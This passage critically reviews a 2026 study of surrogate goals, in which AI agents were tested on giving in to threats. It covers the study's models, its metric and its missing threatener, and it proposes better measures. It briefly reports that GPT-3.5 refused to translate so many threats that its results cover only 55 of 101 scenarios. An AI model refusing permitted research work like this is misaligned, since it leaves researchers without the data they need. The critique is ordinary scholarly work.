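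The paper appeared in April 2026, but its models are much older. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Current models might follow simple instructions well enough that the more elaborate methods are unnecessary, but nobody seems to have tested this.

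The experiment also left out the threatener, so no agent had to decide whether to threaten Bob's business or its own money, or to judge whether the surrogate goal was genuine. The main measure was the squared difference between how often a model gave in to each kind of threat, which doesn't show which kind worked better. A threatener who could read the agent would choose the kind that worked better. If the agent gave in to surrogate threats 3 percentage points less often, the threatener in the running example would lose 0.45 units per threat by using them and would threaten the real harm instead.

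Real disputes also give a target more options than giving in or refusing. Bob's agent might answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat.
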